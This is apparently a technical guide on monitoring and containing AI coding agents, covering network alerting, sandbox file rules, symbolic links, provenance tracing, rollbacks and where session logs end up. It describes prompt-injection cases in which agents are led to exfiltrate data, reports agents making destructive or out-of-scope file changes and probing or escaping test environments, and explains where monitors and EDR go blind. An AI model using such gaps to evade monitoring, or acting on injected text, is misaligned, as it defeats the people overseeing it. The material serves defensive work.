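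This arrangement is sensible, but OpenAI's account doesn't include figures for how often the triage agent is right. The events show what the user requested and what the agent did, so the agent's intentions can only be inferred. A plausible request can also hide a malicious instruction, as it did in Anthropic's test with the emailed prompt.

The triage agent could itself be targeted by prompt injection, because it reads prompts and tool output that may contain an attacker's text. After that test, Anthropic staff shared the malicious prompt in the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that internal agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. An agent that reads security logs should have only the credentials it needs to read them and no open route to the internet.

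### What a virtual machine hides

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It records which processes start, which files they change and where they connect, and it alerts the security team to suspicious patterns. EDR can observe a command run in a process sandbox as it would any other process on the host.

In Claude Cowork, commands run under the virtual machine's own kernel, so endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on the host detects only the program that runs the virtual machine. Companies evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their EDR software could not inspect the activity inside, which was blocked by the same isolation that contained Claude. Anthropic tells customers that EDR software also cannot observe Cowork sessions in the cloud, because those sessions do not run on the customer's computers.

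In May 2026, Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, which it acknowledged was weaker than live monitoring. By the time someone retrieves a log, any stolen data has already left. The log may not look suspicious either, because, as Anthropic points out, when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

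By November 2026, Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* described a real-time stream of events that customers could send to their security systems. This removes most of the delay, but the events are Cowork's own reports of prompts, tool calls and approvals. If a test suite started a hidden process on an ordinary host, EDR could record that process, whereas Cowork's stream would contain only the tool call that ran the tests, without the text of the command under the default settings.

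Companies can still monitor some of a virtual machine's activity from outside the guest. Its traffic crosses the host and the company's network, so proxy decisions and connection summaries remain available. Companies can also monitor the virtual machine's files from the host. Elastic's detection rule *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* alerts on unexpected changes to the files Cowork's virtual machine starts from, because altered files could carry an attacker's code into later sessions. A security sensor inside the guest would provide more detail, but code that took over the guest could disable it.

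A company that must monitor every process with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software may prefer a process sandbox to a virtual machine. The sandbox lacks a separate kernel but keeps the agent's commands visible to the EDR software. For code from unknown sources, the separate kernel matters more than the lost visibility, if the company records the network traffic outside the virtual machine.

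### Which alerts are useful

An agent's ordinary work can look strange, since it may install tools, scan a project and contact new websites within a few minutes. Alerts work best on traffic that is normally dull. GitLab makes this argument about package mirrors, where connections are short, downloads are small and most requests succeed. A departure from that pattern is easy to spot:

- A refused destination shows that something tried to leave the allowlist. One refusal may only be a tool checking for updates, but a series of refusals for different hosts deserves a look, especially if it starts after the agent has read an unfamiliar page.
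- An unusual volume of outgoing data is suspicious in a sandbox that should mostly download. The threshold should apply to a whole session as well as to single connections, because many small uploads can add up to a large one.
- A connection that stays open long after a package download should have finished may be a channel for remote control. Monitors often write a summary only when a connection closes, so this alert has to check open connections too.
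- Any call to a mirror's administration pages is suspicious. GitLab also suggests an alert for a run of requests for packages that do not exist.

Refusals can also show where the rules need adjusting. This is partly why OpenAI tracks how often its network sandbox blocks or prompts. If the rules regularly block legitimate work, staff will learn to ignore the alerts.

In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI says it is adding intrusion, exfiltration and volume detection to approved connections as well. It is also adding deception-based tripwires. A typical one is a fake cloud key that no task needs, so any attempt to use it strongly suggests theft.

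### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a company's agents make a million connections a day, five of which are harmful. A detector catches 80% of harmful connections and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones:

- Of the five harmful connections, it flags four.
- Of the 999,995 harmless connections, it flags about 1,000.

Only about one alert in 250 identifies a harmful connection. At two minutes per alert, checking them all would take more than 33 hours of work a day, and the detector would still have missed one harmful connection. Its false alarm rate would have to be 250 times lower for half of its alerts to be correct, assuming it caught just as many attacks.

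A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a triage system reviews the flagged connections and keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. The security team then receives about ten false alerts a day and, on average, 3.6 true ones. That is a manageable number, but the two checks together catch 72% of the harmful connections, down from 80% with the first check alone. The calculation also assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes. If both flag every unfamiliar host, the second will remove far fewer false alarms.

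Grouping alerts by session also saves work, because one installation that contacts hundreds of addresses can trigger hundreds of alerts that all have the same explanation. This is a practical reason to label network records with their session.

Fixed rules that each cover a narrow type of traffic avoid many false alarms. For example, harmless installers make no administrative calls to a package mirror, so a rule that flags those calls should raise almost no false alarms, however many packages the agents download.

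A threshold on upload volume can detect bulk copying but miss the theft of a small secret. An alert that fires when a session uploads more than 10 MB will catch someone copying a 200 MB repository. But the secret part of an Amazon cloud key is only 40 characters long, shorter than the headers of an ordinary web request, and a threshold low enough to detect 40 extra bytes would flag almost every connection.

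A decrypting proxy can search requests for the cloud key, but only in forms the operator has configured it to detect. The developer in the running example shouldn't rely on monitoring to protect the key. Keeping it out of the sandbox and blocking unlisted hosts are more reliable, and a fake key left in the sandbox would reveal an attempted theft.

### Recording, alerting and blocking

A monitor can record an event for later review, alert a person or block the action. Recording takes the fewest resources and never interrupts legitimate work, but it can't prevent a leak. After a leak, the record helps the company find out what data left, which keys to cancel and whether other sessions contacted the same host.

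An alert can limit the damage if someone responds before the activity ends. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity by a model. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers. A response within those times could interrupt an intrusion that lasts for days, such as the one in July 2026, whose missed warnings a later section covers. It would be far too slow to prevent the theft of a key, which can be sent out in a single request.

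Anthropic began blocking suspicious tool calls to prevent harm after its models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In August 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When the classifier flags either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

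Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to continuously monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network activity. They have to give their monitor the scope of each exercise, because a connection that is legitimate in one test may be forbidden in another. For training, Anthropic modified its classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

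A classifier that reviews commands before they run can't replace an egress proxy. Like a person reading an approval prompt, the classifier can miss a connection that nothing in the command suggests. The proxy makes its decision later, when the running code tries to connect, so it can stop that connection.

Products also differ in which actions they review. Codex's automatic reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox. If the network policy allows a host, a sandboxed command can upload data there without review. Anthropic can also check tool results in Claude Code and Cowork before the model reads them, which may catch an injected instruction before the agent acts on it. These checks slow the agent, but Anthropic accepts the delay because a later search of the logs may find nothing unusual.

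False alarms are more disruptive when the monitor blocks actions. If a company's agents made a million ordinary tool calls a day, the 0.4% false alarm rate of Claude Code's auto mode classifier would cause 4,000 unnecessary blocks a day. This may be tolerable when the agent can try another approach, but is much less tolerable when each block ends the task, as in Anthropic's evaluations. Ending a task is easier to justify for a dangerous test than for a developer's routine work.

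The operator has to decide what happens when the monitor fails. In Cowork's auto mode, if the classifier can't run or gives no usable answer, Cowork denies the tool call and records the reason. Anthropic labels deliberate blocks and classifier outages separately, so administrators can tell an attack from an outage. For a network proxy, denying by default is usually right, since a failed download is easier to repair than a leaked key. If a collector that only receives logs goes offline, stopping every agent would be excessive for supervised work on public code but reasonable for unattended work with private data.

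## How are an agent's file accesses restricted and its file changes tracked?

Network records can show that a new package contacted a server, but not whether it read the cloud key or changed the developer's shell settings. The developer also needs rules that limit which files a command can access, and a record of which files it read or changed.

### Default rules in Claude Code and Codex

According to Anthropic, as of October 2026, sandboxed commands in Claude Code could write to the working directory, a per-user temporary directory, and any directories the user had added. According to OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, Codex limits writing to the workspace, which includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`. Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control.

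The rules for reading are looser, and the defaults described earlier leave the cloud key readable in Claude Code and the Windows version of Codex. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that sandboxed commands could also read `~/.ssh/`, which holds login keys for other machines. A developer can check any set-up by having the agent run `wc -c ~/.aws/credentials`, which opens the file but prints only its length. In Claude Code, the agent has to run this command itself because commands the user types at the `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

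Blocking the whole home directory and re-allowing only the project is safer than listing forbidden directories one by one, though it may break tools that keep their settings in the home directory. In Claude Code, the relative path `.` refers to the project only in the project's settings file. In the user's settings it refers to `~/.claude`, so a developer who uses `.` there to re-allow the project will leave the agent blocked from it.

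Claude Code has since made this simpler by adding the setting `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which covers both the file tools and sandboxed commands, so the developer doesn't need a separate rule for each. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in auto mode, Claude Code asks the user about the first read that a file tool attempts outside the working directories, and one of the answers turns the setting on. Claude Code doesn't ask in background sessions or in runs without a user, so people who run agents that way should turn the setting on beforehand.

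Rules that apply to files are more dependable than rules that apply to particular tools or commands. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a restriction on the harness's file tools did not cover shell commands. In 52, a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect on files.

### Mounts and symbolic links

When an agent runs in a container or virtual machine, its mounts determine which host files it can reach, and each mount can have its own mode. Anthropic's Claude Cowork has three modes. Read-only suits reference material, and read-write suits the project itself. The third mode lets the agent create and change files but not delete them. This gives limited protection, because the agent can still overwrite a file's entire contents. Among the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, 44% involved writing and 39% involved deletion.

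A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path. Suppose the project contains a link named `settings` that points to `~/.aws`. The path `settings/credentials` then looks like a file in the project. A program that checks only the text of the path will approve a request to open it, and the operating system will follow the link and open the cloud key. Anthropic therefore says that a program must resolve links before it checks a path. Here the resolved path is `~/.aws/credentials`, which is outside the project, so the program refuses the request.

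This order matters most for programs on the host, such as a harness's file tools or the software that shares folders with a virtual machine. In a container, the kernel follows the link within the container's own file tree, where the key doesn't exist. A link can also change after a program checks it, so a rule the kernel enforces as it opens the file is safer than an earlier check by the harness.

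### Workspace files that other programs run

The agent needs to change files in the workspace, but some of those files control what other programs run. A git hook, for example, is a script in `.git/hooks` that git runs at set points, such as before each commit. If the new package could write a hook there, the developer's next commit would run it outside the sandbox with the developer's full rights. The agent's own configuration is just as sensitive, because it can define hooks and MCP servers. Zhong and colleagues also found agents changing an editor's security settings. This was possible because the harness allowed all writes inside the project.

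Codex makes `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only, along with everything inside them. If `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. Git stores commits in `.git`, so sandboxed commands can't make commits.

As of June 2026, Claude Code's sandbox let commands in a linked worktree, which is an extra working copy of a repository, write to the repository's shared `.git` directory so that commits would work, but it blocked writes to `hooks/` and `config` there. This is more convenient than Codex's rule, but it lets commands damage the project's history. Codex's rule is better for unattended work because the developer can make the commit after reviewing the changes.

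Claude Code also has a separate check on sensitive paths, which Anthropic says include `.git`, `.claude`, `.vscode`, `.idea` and `.husky`. Writes to these paths normally need approval. In auto mode, the classifier reviews them even if a user's rule would allow them. Bypassing permissions turns the check off, so people who do this need limits from the operating system. Anthropic's *sandbox environments* explains that the runtime that wraps the whole harness blocks the most dangerous writes without any configuration, and that its rules denying writes override those allowing them.

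No list of protected paths can cover every file that could cause code to run on the developer's machine. Test files, build scripts and lock files can all do this, and the agent in the running example has to change at least one of them. The developer should therefore check what has changed before running anything from the project outside the sandbox.

### Four ways to track file activity

Suppose that while fixing the test, the agent edits a source file and updates the lock file, which lists the exact version of each package. It also creates a temporary file that it later deletes, and reads the cloud key.

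An overlay filesystem presents two layers as one set of files. The lower layer holds the original files and is read-only. The upper layer starts empty and receives every write. When an agent edits an original file, the filesystem copies it to the upper layer and changes the copy. When an agent deletes an original file, the filesystem hides it by adding a marker to the upper layer. For example, an agent might edit a source file, create a lock file, create and then delete a temporary file, and read a key. At the end, the upper layer contains the edited source file and the lock file. It has no trace of the temporary file, which existed only in that layer, or of the agent reading the key, which wrote nothing.

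A snapshot records the state of the files at one moment. In the simplest version, a script lists every file with a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, before the agent starts and again after it finishes. A different hash means the file has changed. To show how it changed, the snapshot must also keep a copy of the file. Filesystems such as Btrfs and ZFS do this efficiently because successive versions share unchanged data.

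Comparing snapshots doesn't reveal changes that were made and undone between them. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) rates the method's resistance to attackers as poor for this reason. Taking a snapshot after every command misses fewer of these changes. Keeping other programs out of the workspace also helps, because a snapshot doesn't show whether the agent or the developer made a change.

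Linux can also report file activity as it happens, through inotify. A monitoring program registers a watch on a directory, and the kernel queues an event whenever a process creates, opens, changes or deletes a file there. The event names the file but not the process responsible. Each watch covers one directory, so the monitor must add another for every subdirectory and can miss files created there before it does. A burst of activity can overflow the queue, and the kernel then drops events.

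The newer fanotify interface can cover a whole filesystem and identify the process that caused each event. It can also make the kernel wait for a decision before it opens a file, so a monitor could block a read of the key. These functions need administrator rights. Neither interface reports changes that a program makes by mapping a file into memory.

The fourth method records file accesses together with the process that made them. In the Linux audit system, an administrator can write a rule for a file such as `~/.aws/credentials`. Each time a process tries to open the file, the kernel records the time, the process, its parent, the user account and whether the attempt succeeded. An eBPF program does similar work more flexibly. The kernel checks this small program for safety and then runs it at chosen points, such as whenever a process opens a file. The program can discard irrelevant events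 before recording them.

| Action | Overlay | Snapshots before and after | inotify or fanotify | Audit or eBPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the source file | Yes, with the new contents | Yes, with the contents if the snapshot keeps a copy | Yes, without the contents | Yes, with the process but not the contents |
| Changes the lock file | Yes, with the new contents | Yes, with the contents if the snapshot keeps a copy | Yes, without the contents | Yes, with the process but not the contents |
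| Creates and deletes a temporary file | No | No | Yes, if it covers the directory | Yes, if a rule covers the directory |
| Reads the cloud key | No | No | Only if it covers `~/.aws` | Yes, if a rule covers reads of the key |

Overlays and snapshots therefore work well for code review, but investigating a stolen key requires one of the other two methods. A developer who has blocked access to the key needs only snapshots. If the key has to stay readable, a single audit rule for that file adds almost no overhead and produces few records.

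### What git diff and docker diff leave out

Most developers check an agent's work with `git diff`, which compares the files that git tracks with an earlier version. Container users also have `docker diff`, which lists changes in the container's own writable layer. Suppose the agent works in a container with the project mounted from the host:

| Change | `git diff` | `docker diff` |
|---|---|---|
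| Edit to a tracked source file or lock file | Yes | No |
| New file that nobody has added to git | No | No |
| Edit to an ignored file, such as `.env` | No | No |
| New script in `.git/hooks` | No | No |
| Package installed in the container's system folders | No | Yes |

The container's writable layer doesn't include mounted directories, so `docker diff` omits all changes to a mounted project. Its output can be empty even if the agent has rewritten every source file.

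`git status` lists new files, and with `--ignored` it also lists ignored ones, but it doesn't show whether an ignored file has changed. Zhong and colleagues point out that ignored files are often the sensitive ones. If the agent has made commits, a plain `git diff` may show nothing, so the developer should compare the project with the commit from before the session. An agent that can write to `.git` can also delete or alter the history that git uses for the comparison. A snapshot stored outside the agent's reach avoids these problems.

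### Connecting file activity to the agent's instructions

An audit record can show that a Python process opened the cloud key, but not what led to it. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF to connect the two. One set of probes copies the harness's traffic with the model at the point where the encryption library handles it in readable form. Another records processes, file openings and network connections. The system then links a model's reply to later events in three ways:

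- It follows each new process back to the agent that started it.
- It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply.
- It matches file names, addresses and commands in the reply with those in the events.

AgentSight uses a second language model to read the combined record and look for actions that don't fit the task. In one test, an agent had to build a project whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then read the system's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model rated the activity as a likely attack. The test shows that the design can work, but it covered only one staged attack, so it doesn't measure how often AgentSight would miss attacks or raise false alarms.

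AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%, an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with monitoring and three times without. The largest slowdown was 1.1 seconds on a 22.5-second task, and the model's response time alone could vary by that much. The results support a low overhead, but they are too noisy to establish the exact percentages.

These links can break when data passes through a file. Suppose the agent writes a configuration file and a separate program reads it a minute later. The second program didn't descend from the agent, so a record of parent and child processes won't connect them. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, solve this by marking both processes and files:

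1. A process that the agent starts inherits the agent's mark.
2. A marked process marks any regular file it writes.
3. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked too.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

In the test, a script started by an agent wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program then read it. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions ran 30 times on each of two machines and reconstructed the full chain every time. An ordinary application trace could not follow the chain once the file left the agent's own software. Agent-Warden added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time.

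The fourth rule produces false links, because a parent may never use what its child produced. Cui and colleagues accept this so that they don't lose track of short-lived processes. The system also doesn't follow memory-mapped files or network connections. Its file marks disappear when the computer restarts or the kernel frees the memory that holds them, so it is better for tracing what happened to the agent's lock file within a session than for finding the cause of a problem the developer discovers a week later.

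### Overhead and lost records

File monitoring uses more processor time when a task touches many files. Houssel and colleagues tested eBPF programs while a benchmark wrote 50,000 files. Recording successful file creations at the points where Linux makes its security decisions raised processor time by about 7% with the most efficient type of program and 13% with the least efficient. These results are compatible with AgentSight's lower figures, because a coding agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. An agent that installs hundreds of packages will behave more like the benchmark.

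LSM programs, the most efficient type, run after the kernel has copied the file name, so a process can't swap the name after the monitor reads it. They can also attach to a single container, so activity elsewhere on the machine doesn't trigger them. In a test that started many processes, this cut the overhead to 0.45%, compared with 1.66% when the monitor recorded everything and filtered it later.

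Lost records are a more serious problem than overhead. Houssel and colleagues tested five open-source systems that record the history of files and processes. The four that built a graph of events lost 90 to 100% of their records in most of the tests. The fifth, eAudit, wrote a plain stream of events and lost none, although it raised processor time by 12% in the file test. Newer products may do better, because the tests produced events in heavy bursts and only one of the five systems was still actively maintained. An operator can check a product for lost records in a few minutes by creating 10,000 files in quick succession and counting the matching records.

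The monitor should also distinguish successful accesses from refused ones. A refused attempt to read the cloud key is a useful warning, but an investigator who mistakes it for a successful read may replace a key that never leaked.

### Reviewing changes before they reach the real files

An overlay or a copy lets the developer decide later which changes to keep. The agent works on the copy, the developer reviews the differences, and a program outside the sandbox applies the approved changes to the real project. This review shows a command's effects, which an approval prompt cannot. The program that applies the changes must not follow symbolic links that the agent created, or it could write outside the project.

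Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that holds all of an agent's file changes until the user accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can undo a mistake.

A test of YoloFS used 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code went ahead in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it treated the damage as expected. For example, it regarded the deletion of a source folder as normal for a deployment script. Those changes were still awaiting review, so a user could have rejected them.

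The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out. In a real project, installing a package can add thousands of files, and a reviewer may skim the list of changes just as people skim approval prompts. It helps to start with the files that other programs run, such as hooks and build scripts, and then check the package names in the lock file. The developer can rebuild the installed packages from the lock file instead of copying them out.

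Ordinary overlays are good enough for a single review at the end, but less suited to taking a snapshot after every command. OverlayFS, the standard Linux version, copies a whole file when a program renames it, and in tests by Zhong and colleagues it could not go beyond about 50 snapshots. YoloFS avoided both problems and applied more than 100,000 changed files in 3.5 seconds, but it needs its own kernel filesystem, which supports only two Linux versions.

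### What a rollback restores

A rollback returns some part of the system to an earlier state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent systems and found that they save different things. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the conversation and the progress of the task, but not the project's files. The coding agent Cline saves the workspace and lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, a cloud sandbox service, saves the whole environment, including its memory and running programs.

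Even a workspace checkpoint may be incomplete. If the user has enabled checkpoints, Hermes, a general-purpose agent, takes one before it writes files or runs a command it recognises as destructive. By default it keeps at most 20 per project and leaves out files larger than 10 MB. Hermes may therefore be unable to restore a large database deleted by a script that it didn't recognise as destructive.

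Restoring only the files can also leave the agent with false beliefs. If the developer returns the project to its state before the package was installed but keeps the conversation, it will still contain a message that the tests passed, which is no longer true of the restored files. Restoring both, or having the agent run the tests again, avoids this. Running programs cause a similar problem. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) restores files and memory together because a program may still hold the contents of files that the rollback has removed.

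The speed of saving and restoring a sandbox matters mainly to systems that roll back constantly, for example to try many solutions to one problem, and very little to a developer who undoes one bad edit a day. In tests by Dong and colleagues, E2B took about 1.1 seconds to save a sandbox and 0.4 seconds to restore it. DeltaBox took 11 milliseconds to save one and usually about 2 milliseconds to restore it, because it stores only what has changed since the last checkpoint.

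On some filesystems, restoring a snapshot discards everything that came after it, including the files that would show what went wrong. If there is any sign of an attack, the developer should save a copy of the damaged state before restoring.

A rollback can't recall data that has already left over the network because, as Wu and colleagues explain, restoring a checkpoint doesn't change the outside world. If the new package sent the cloud key to a stranger's server, restoring the laptop doesn't remove the stranger's copy. The key can also leave the laptop without an attacker. If the agent runs a command that prints the key, the harness adds the output to the conversation and sends it to the model provider with the next request.

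Some systems therefore act before the damage is done. YoloFS asks the user before a command reads a file in the home directory, unless a rule already covers it. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's external actions until it has checked the task as a whole. This could work for an email or a payment, but not for a package download, because the agent needs the package to continue. If the key may already have left the machine, the developer has to cancel it and issue a new one, even after a rollback.

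## Where do an agent's logs and caches end up, and how can they be redirected?

Restoring a project's files doesn't remove copies of data that a session saved outside the project. For example, if a command in the running example prints the cloud key, Claude Code writes the key to a transcript in the developer's home directory. To control such copies, the developer has to know which programs write them and where.

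### What a session leaves behind

The harness writes the most revealing files. According to Anthropic, anything that passes through a tool goes into Claude Code's transcript, including file contents, command output and pasted text. The transcript can also contain the system prompt and the instruction files Claude Code loaded. Claude Code doesn't encrypt the transcript, so only the operating system's file permissions protect it.

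Those permissions do little to protect against code that runs under the developer's own account. Under the default read rules described earlier, a sandboxed command can open the transcripts of past sessions. A developer who blocks `~/.aws` today may still expose a key in a transcript because a command printed it three weeks ago. The list of forbidden paths should include `~/.claude/projects`, where the transcripts are stored.

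The programs the agent runs also leave files. In the running example, `pytest` creates a `.pytest_cache` directory in the project, and Python stores compiled code in `__pycache__` directories beside the source files. On Linux, pip keeps downloaded packages in `~/.cache/pip`. Programs that download AI models often cache them under the home directory too, and these can take up many gigabytes.

Bash saves the commands that a person types in an interactive session, usually in `~/.bash_history`. Harnesses mostly start non-interactive shells, which save no history, so an investigator who relies on this file will miss most of what an agent ran.

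When a program crashes, the operating system may save a core dump, which is a copy of the program's memory and can contain any key the program had loaded. Containers share the host's core dump setting, which on many Linux systems passes each dump to a program on the host. That program can save the dump outside the directories the developer prepared for the container. Docker's `--ulimit core=0` option prevents ordinary dump files, but Linux does not enforce that limit on dumps passed to a program, so an administrator also has to check that program's settings. A virtual machine keeps its dumps inside the guest.

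Claude Code's `/heapdump` command also saves a copy of the process's memory to a file. The file contains the full conversation and any credentials the process held. Anthropic warns that neither Claude Code's automatic clean-up nor its purge command deletes it.

### Defaults in Claude Code

These defaults apply to Claude Code around version 2.1.288. Some of the paths come from an older edition of Anthropic's guide to the directory, so they are worth checking in an actual installation.

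| Data | Default location and retention | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | `~/.claude/projects/`, 30 days | `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY` stops Claude Code writing them |
| Prompts the user typed | `~/.claude/history.jsonl`, until the user deletes them | The same setting |
| Copies of files before edits | `~/.claude/file-history/`, 30 days | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FILE_CHECKPOINTING` |
| Debug logs, if the user turns them on | `~/.claude/debug/`, 30 days | `CLAUDE_CODE_DEBUG_LOGS_DIR` moves them |
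| Agent memory | `~/.claude/projects/<project>/memory/`, until the user deletes it | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_AUTO_MEMORY` |
| The agent's scratch files | `/tmp/claude-<uid>/` on Linux, as long as the transcript unless the system clears them sooner | `CLAUDE_CODE_TMPDIR` moves them |

The variable `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` changes the location of everything normally stored under `~/.claude`. The setting `cleanupPeriodDays` changes the 30-day limit. Its minimum is 1, and a value of 0 causes an error instead of turning storage off.

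Claude Code doesn't always delete transcripts after 30 days. It skips the clean-up in sessions started with `--bare`, so a build server that uses only this mode may keep transcripts indefinitely. It also pauses the clean-up when it can't safely determine the retention period, for example because a settings file contains an error. Since version 2.1.248, it has kept transcripts from Claude Desktop and Cowork regardless of age unless the user sets a separate limit, an administrator sets `cleanupPeriodDays`, or a special configuration for health data applies.

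To delete one project's data sooner, a developer can run `claude purge`, which first lists what it will delete. The command removes transcripts, memory and matching prompts. It leaves the scratch files, as well as saved shell environments and backups of the main configuration file, because those do not belong to a single project.

### Defaults in Codex

Codex keeps its data under `~/.codex` unless the environment variable `CODEX_HOME` sets another location. The defaults below come from OpenAI's documentation from around version 0.134.0, including *Environment variables* and *Configuration Reference*.

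| Data | Default | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Session history | Saved under `~/.codex`, for example in `history.jsonl` | `history.persistence = "none"` turns it off, and `history.max_bytes` limits its size |
| Diagnostic records | Local stores with a size limit | `log_dir` moves log files and also turns on a plain text log |
| Database for resuming work | In `~/.codex` | `sqlite_home` or `CODEX_SQLITE_HOME` |
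| Agent memory | Off | `features.memories` |
| Temporary files | Commands may write to `/tmp` and `$TMPDIR` | `exclude_slash_tmp` and `exclude_tmpdir_env_var` |

When the history file exceeds its size limit, Codex drops the oldest entries. This saves disk space but makes the file unsuitable as an audit record, because a long, noisy session can push out the entries an investigator needs. OpenAI also lists sessions separately from history among the contents of `~/.codex`, so turning history off may not stop Codex from saving session files. A developer can check this by running a short test session with history off and looking for new files in that directory.

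Setting `log_dir`, even just to move the log files, also turns on `codex-tui.log`, a plain text log that Codex doesn't otherwise write. OpenAI's example puts this log in a subdirectory of the current directory, which is convenient for troubleshooting but could lead someone to commit the log to the project's repository.

### Usage data sent to the vendor

Both products can send usage data to their makers. By default, Codex sends anonymous metrics about its use and health, which OpenAI says contain no personally identifiable information. A metric may name the tool that Codex used, but it leaves out the command. Setting `enabled = false` under `[analytics]` turns these metrics off. That setting doesn't affect Codex's OpenTelemetry export, which is off by default and sends more detailed events to a collector the customer chooses.

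For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists `DISABLE_TELEMETRY`, which turns off telemetry, and `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`, which also stops error reports, feedback and automatic updates. A developer who uses the second setting has to install security fixes some other way. Any value turns these settings on, including `0`, so `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0` still blocks telemetry.

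None of these settings stops the harness from sending prompts and tool results to the model provider.

### Why environment variables are unreliable

Setting an environment variable redirects data only if the program writing the data reads that variable. On Linux, pip follows `XDG_CACHE_HOME`, a common variable for cache directories, but npm does not use it and has its own setting. Many programs find the home directory through `HOME`, whereas OpenSSH gets it from the system's account records. Setting `TMPDIR` redirects temporary files that Python creates through its standard library, but a script with the hard-coded path `/tmp/output` will still write there.

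Even when a program supports a variable, the details can catch users out:

- Despite its name, `CLAUDE_CODE_DEBUG_LOGS_DIR` takes the path of a file, and setting it doesn't turn logging on.
- If a variable has one value in the shell and another in a Claude Code settings file, the value in the settings file normally applies.
- `CODEX_HOME` must name a directory that already exists.
- Codex interprets a relative path in `CODEX_SQLITE_HOME` from the current directory, so the database may end up inside the project.

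Claude Code ignores `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` in a project's settings. This is a sensible exception, because a repository could otherwise choose where the developer's transcripts go.

Moving a whole data directory can also move credentials. Claude Code may keep login credentials in `.credentials.json` under its configuration directory. According to OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration in Chinese, Codex stores its login in a file by default but can use the operating system's password store instead. Copying either directory into a shared log archive could therefore give a working login to anyone who can read the archive.

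### How mounts enforce a location

A developer can use a Docker bind mount to make a host directory available at `/home/agent/.cache` in the container. Every program that writes to that path then writes to the host directory, without having to be configured to do so.

A read-only root filesystem enforces this. Docker's `--read-only` option blocks writes to the container's own file tree, and the developer adds writable mounts where the task needs them. If a build tool ignores `TMPDIR` and writes to `/var/tmp`, the file may go unnoticed when the developer has only set the variable. With a read-only root, the kernel refuses the write, the tool reports an error, and the developer can decide whether to add a mount. The first few runs may fail several times this way, but each failure identifies a location the developer didn't know about.

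Claude Code's process sandbox can restrict where tools write files without a container. Its `allowWrite` setting adds paths to the default writable ones. If a tool needs to write to a path such as `~/.kube`, Anthropic recommends adding that path instead of running the tool outside the sandbox.

Files in a bind mount stay on the host after the container ends, which suits a transcript but not a temporary file that contains a secret. A typing error in the host path can also send data to the wrong place, because Docker's older `-v` option creates the directory if it doesn't exist. The `--mount` option reports an error instead.

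Temporary files can go in tmpfs, a Linux filesystem that keeps its contents in memory. Docker discards a tmpfs mount when the container stops. If the host runs short of memory, it may still move some of the contents to disk, so a machine that handles secrets should encrypt its swap space or turn swap off. Tmpfs also uses memory that programs may need, and if a session ends in a suspicious crash, the developer can't examine the scratch files afterwards.

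### Container output and outside collectors

Whatever the container's main process prints takes a separate route, through a Docker component called a logging driver that stores or forwards it. The default driver, `json-file`, writes to a file on the host and does not limit its size unless an administrator sets a limit. Docker itself writes this log, so it does so even when the container's root filesystem is read-only.

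The harness collects the output of each command, and Docker's logging driver receives only what the harness prints, so it doesn't capture everything an agent does. Codex's non-interactive mode, `codex exec`, prints its messages directly, so Docker records them. Results that a tool writes to a file never reach the driver.

Some Docker logging drivers send output to another machine. Docker may still keep a local copy so that `docker logs` works, and operators who want no copy on the host have to turn this cache off. By default, the container waits if the driver can't keep up. Non-blocking mode lets the container continue by holding messages in a buffer, but Docker drops messages when the buffer fills. That loss is acceptable for routine diagnostics, but the default is better for records that investigators will rely on.

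A collector outside the sandbox is more useful for audit records because it can receive structured events about prompts, tool calls and approvals during the session.

### How long each kind of data should last

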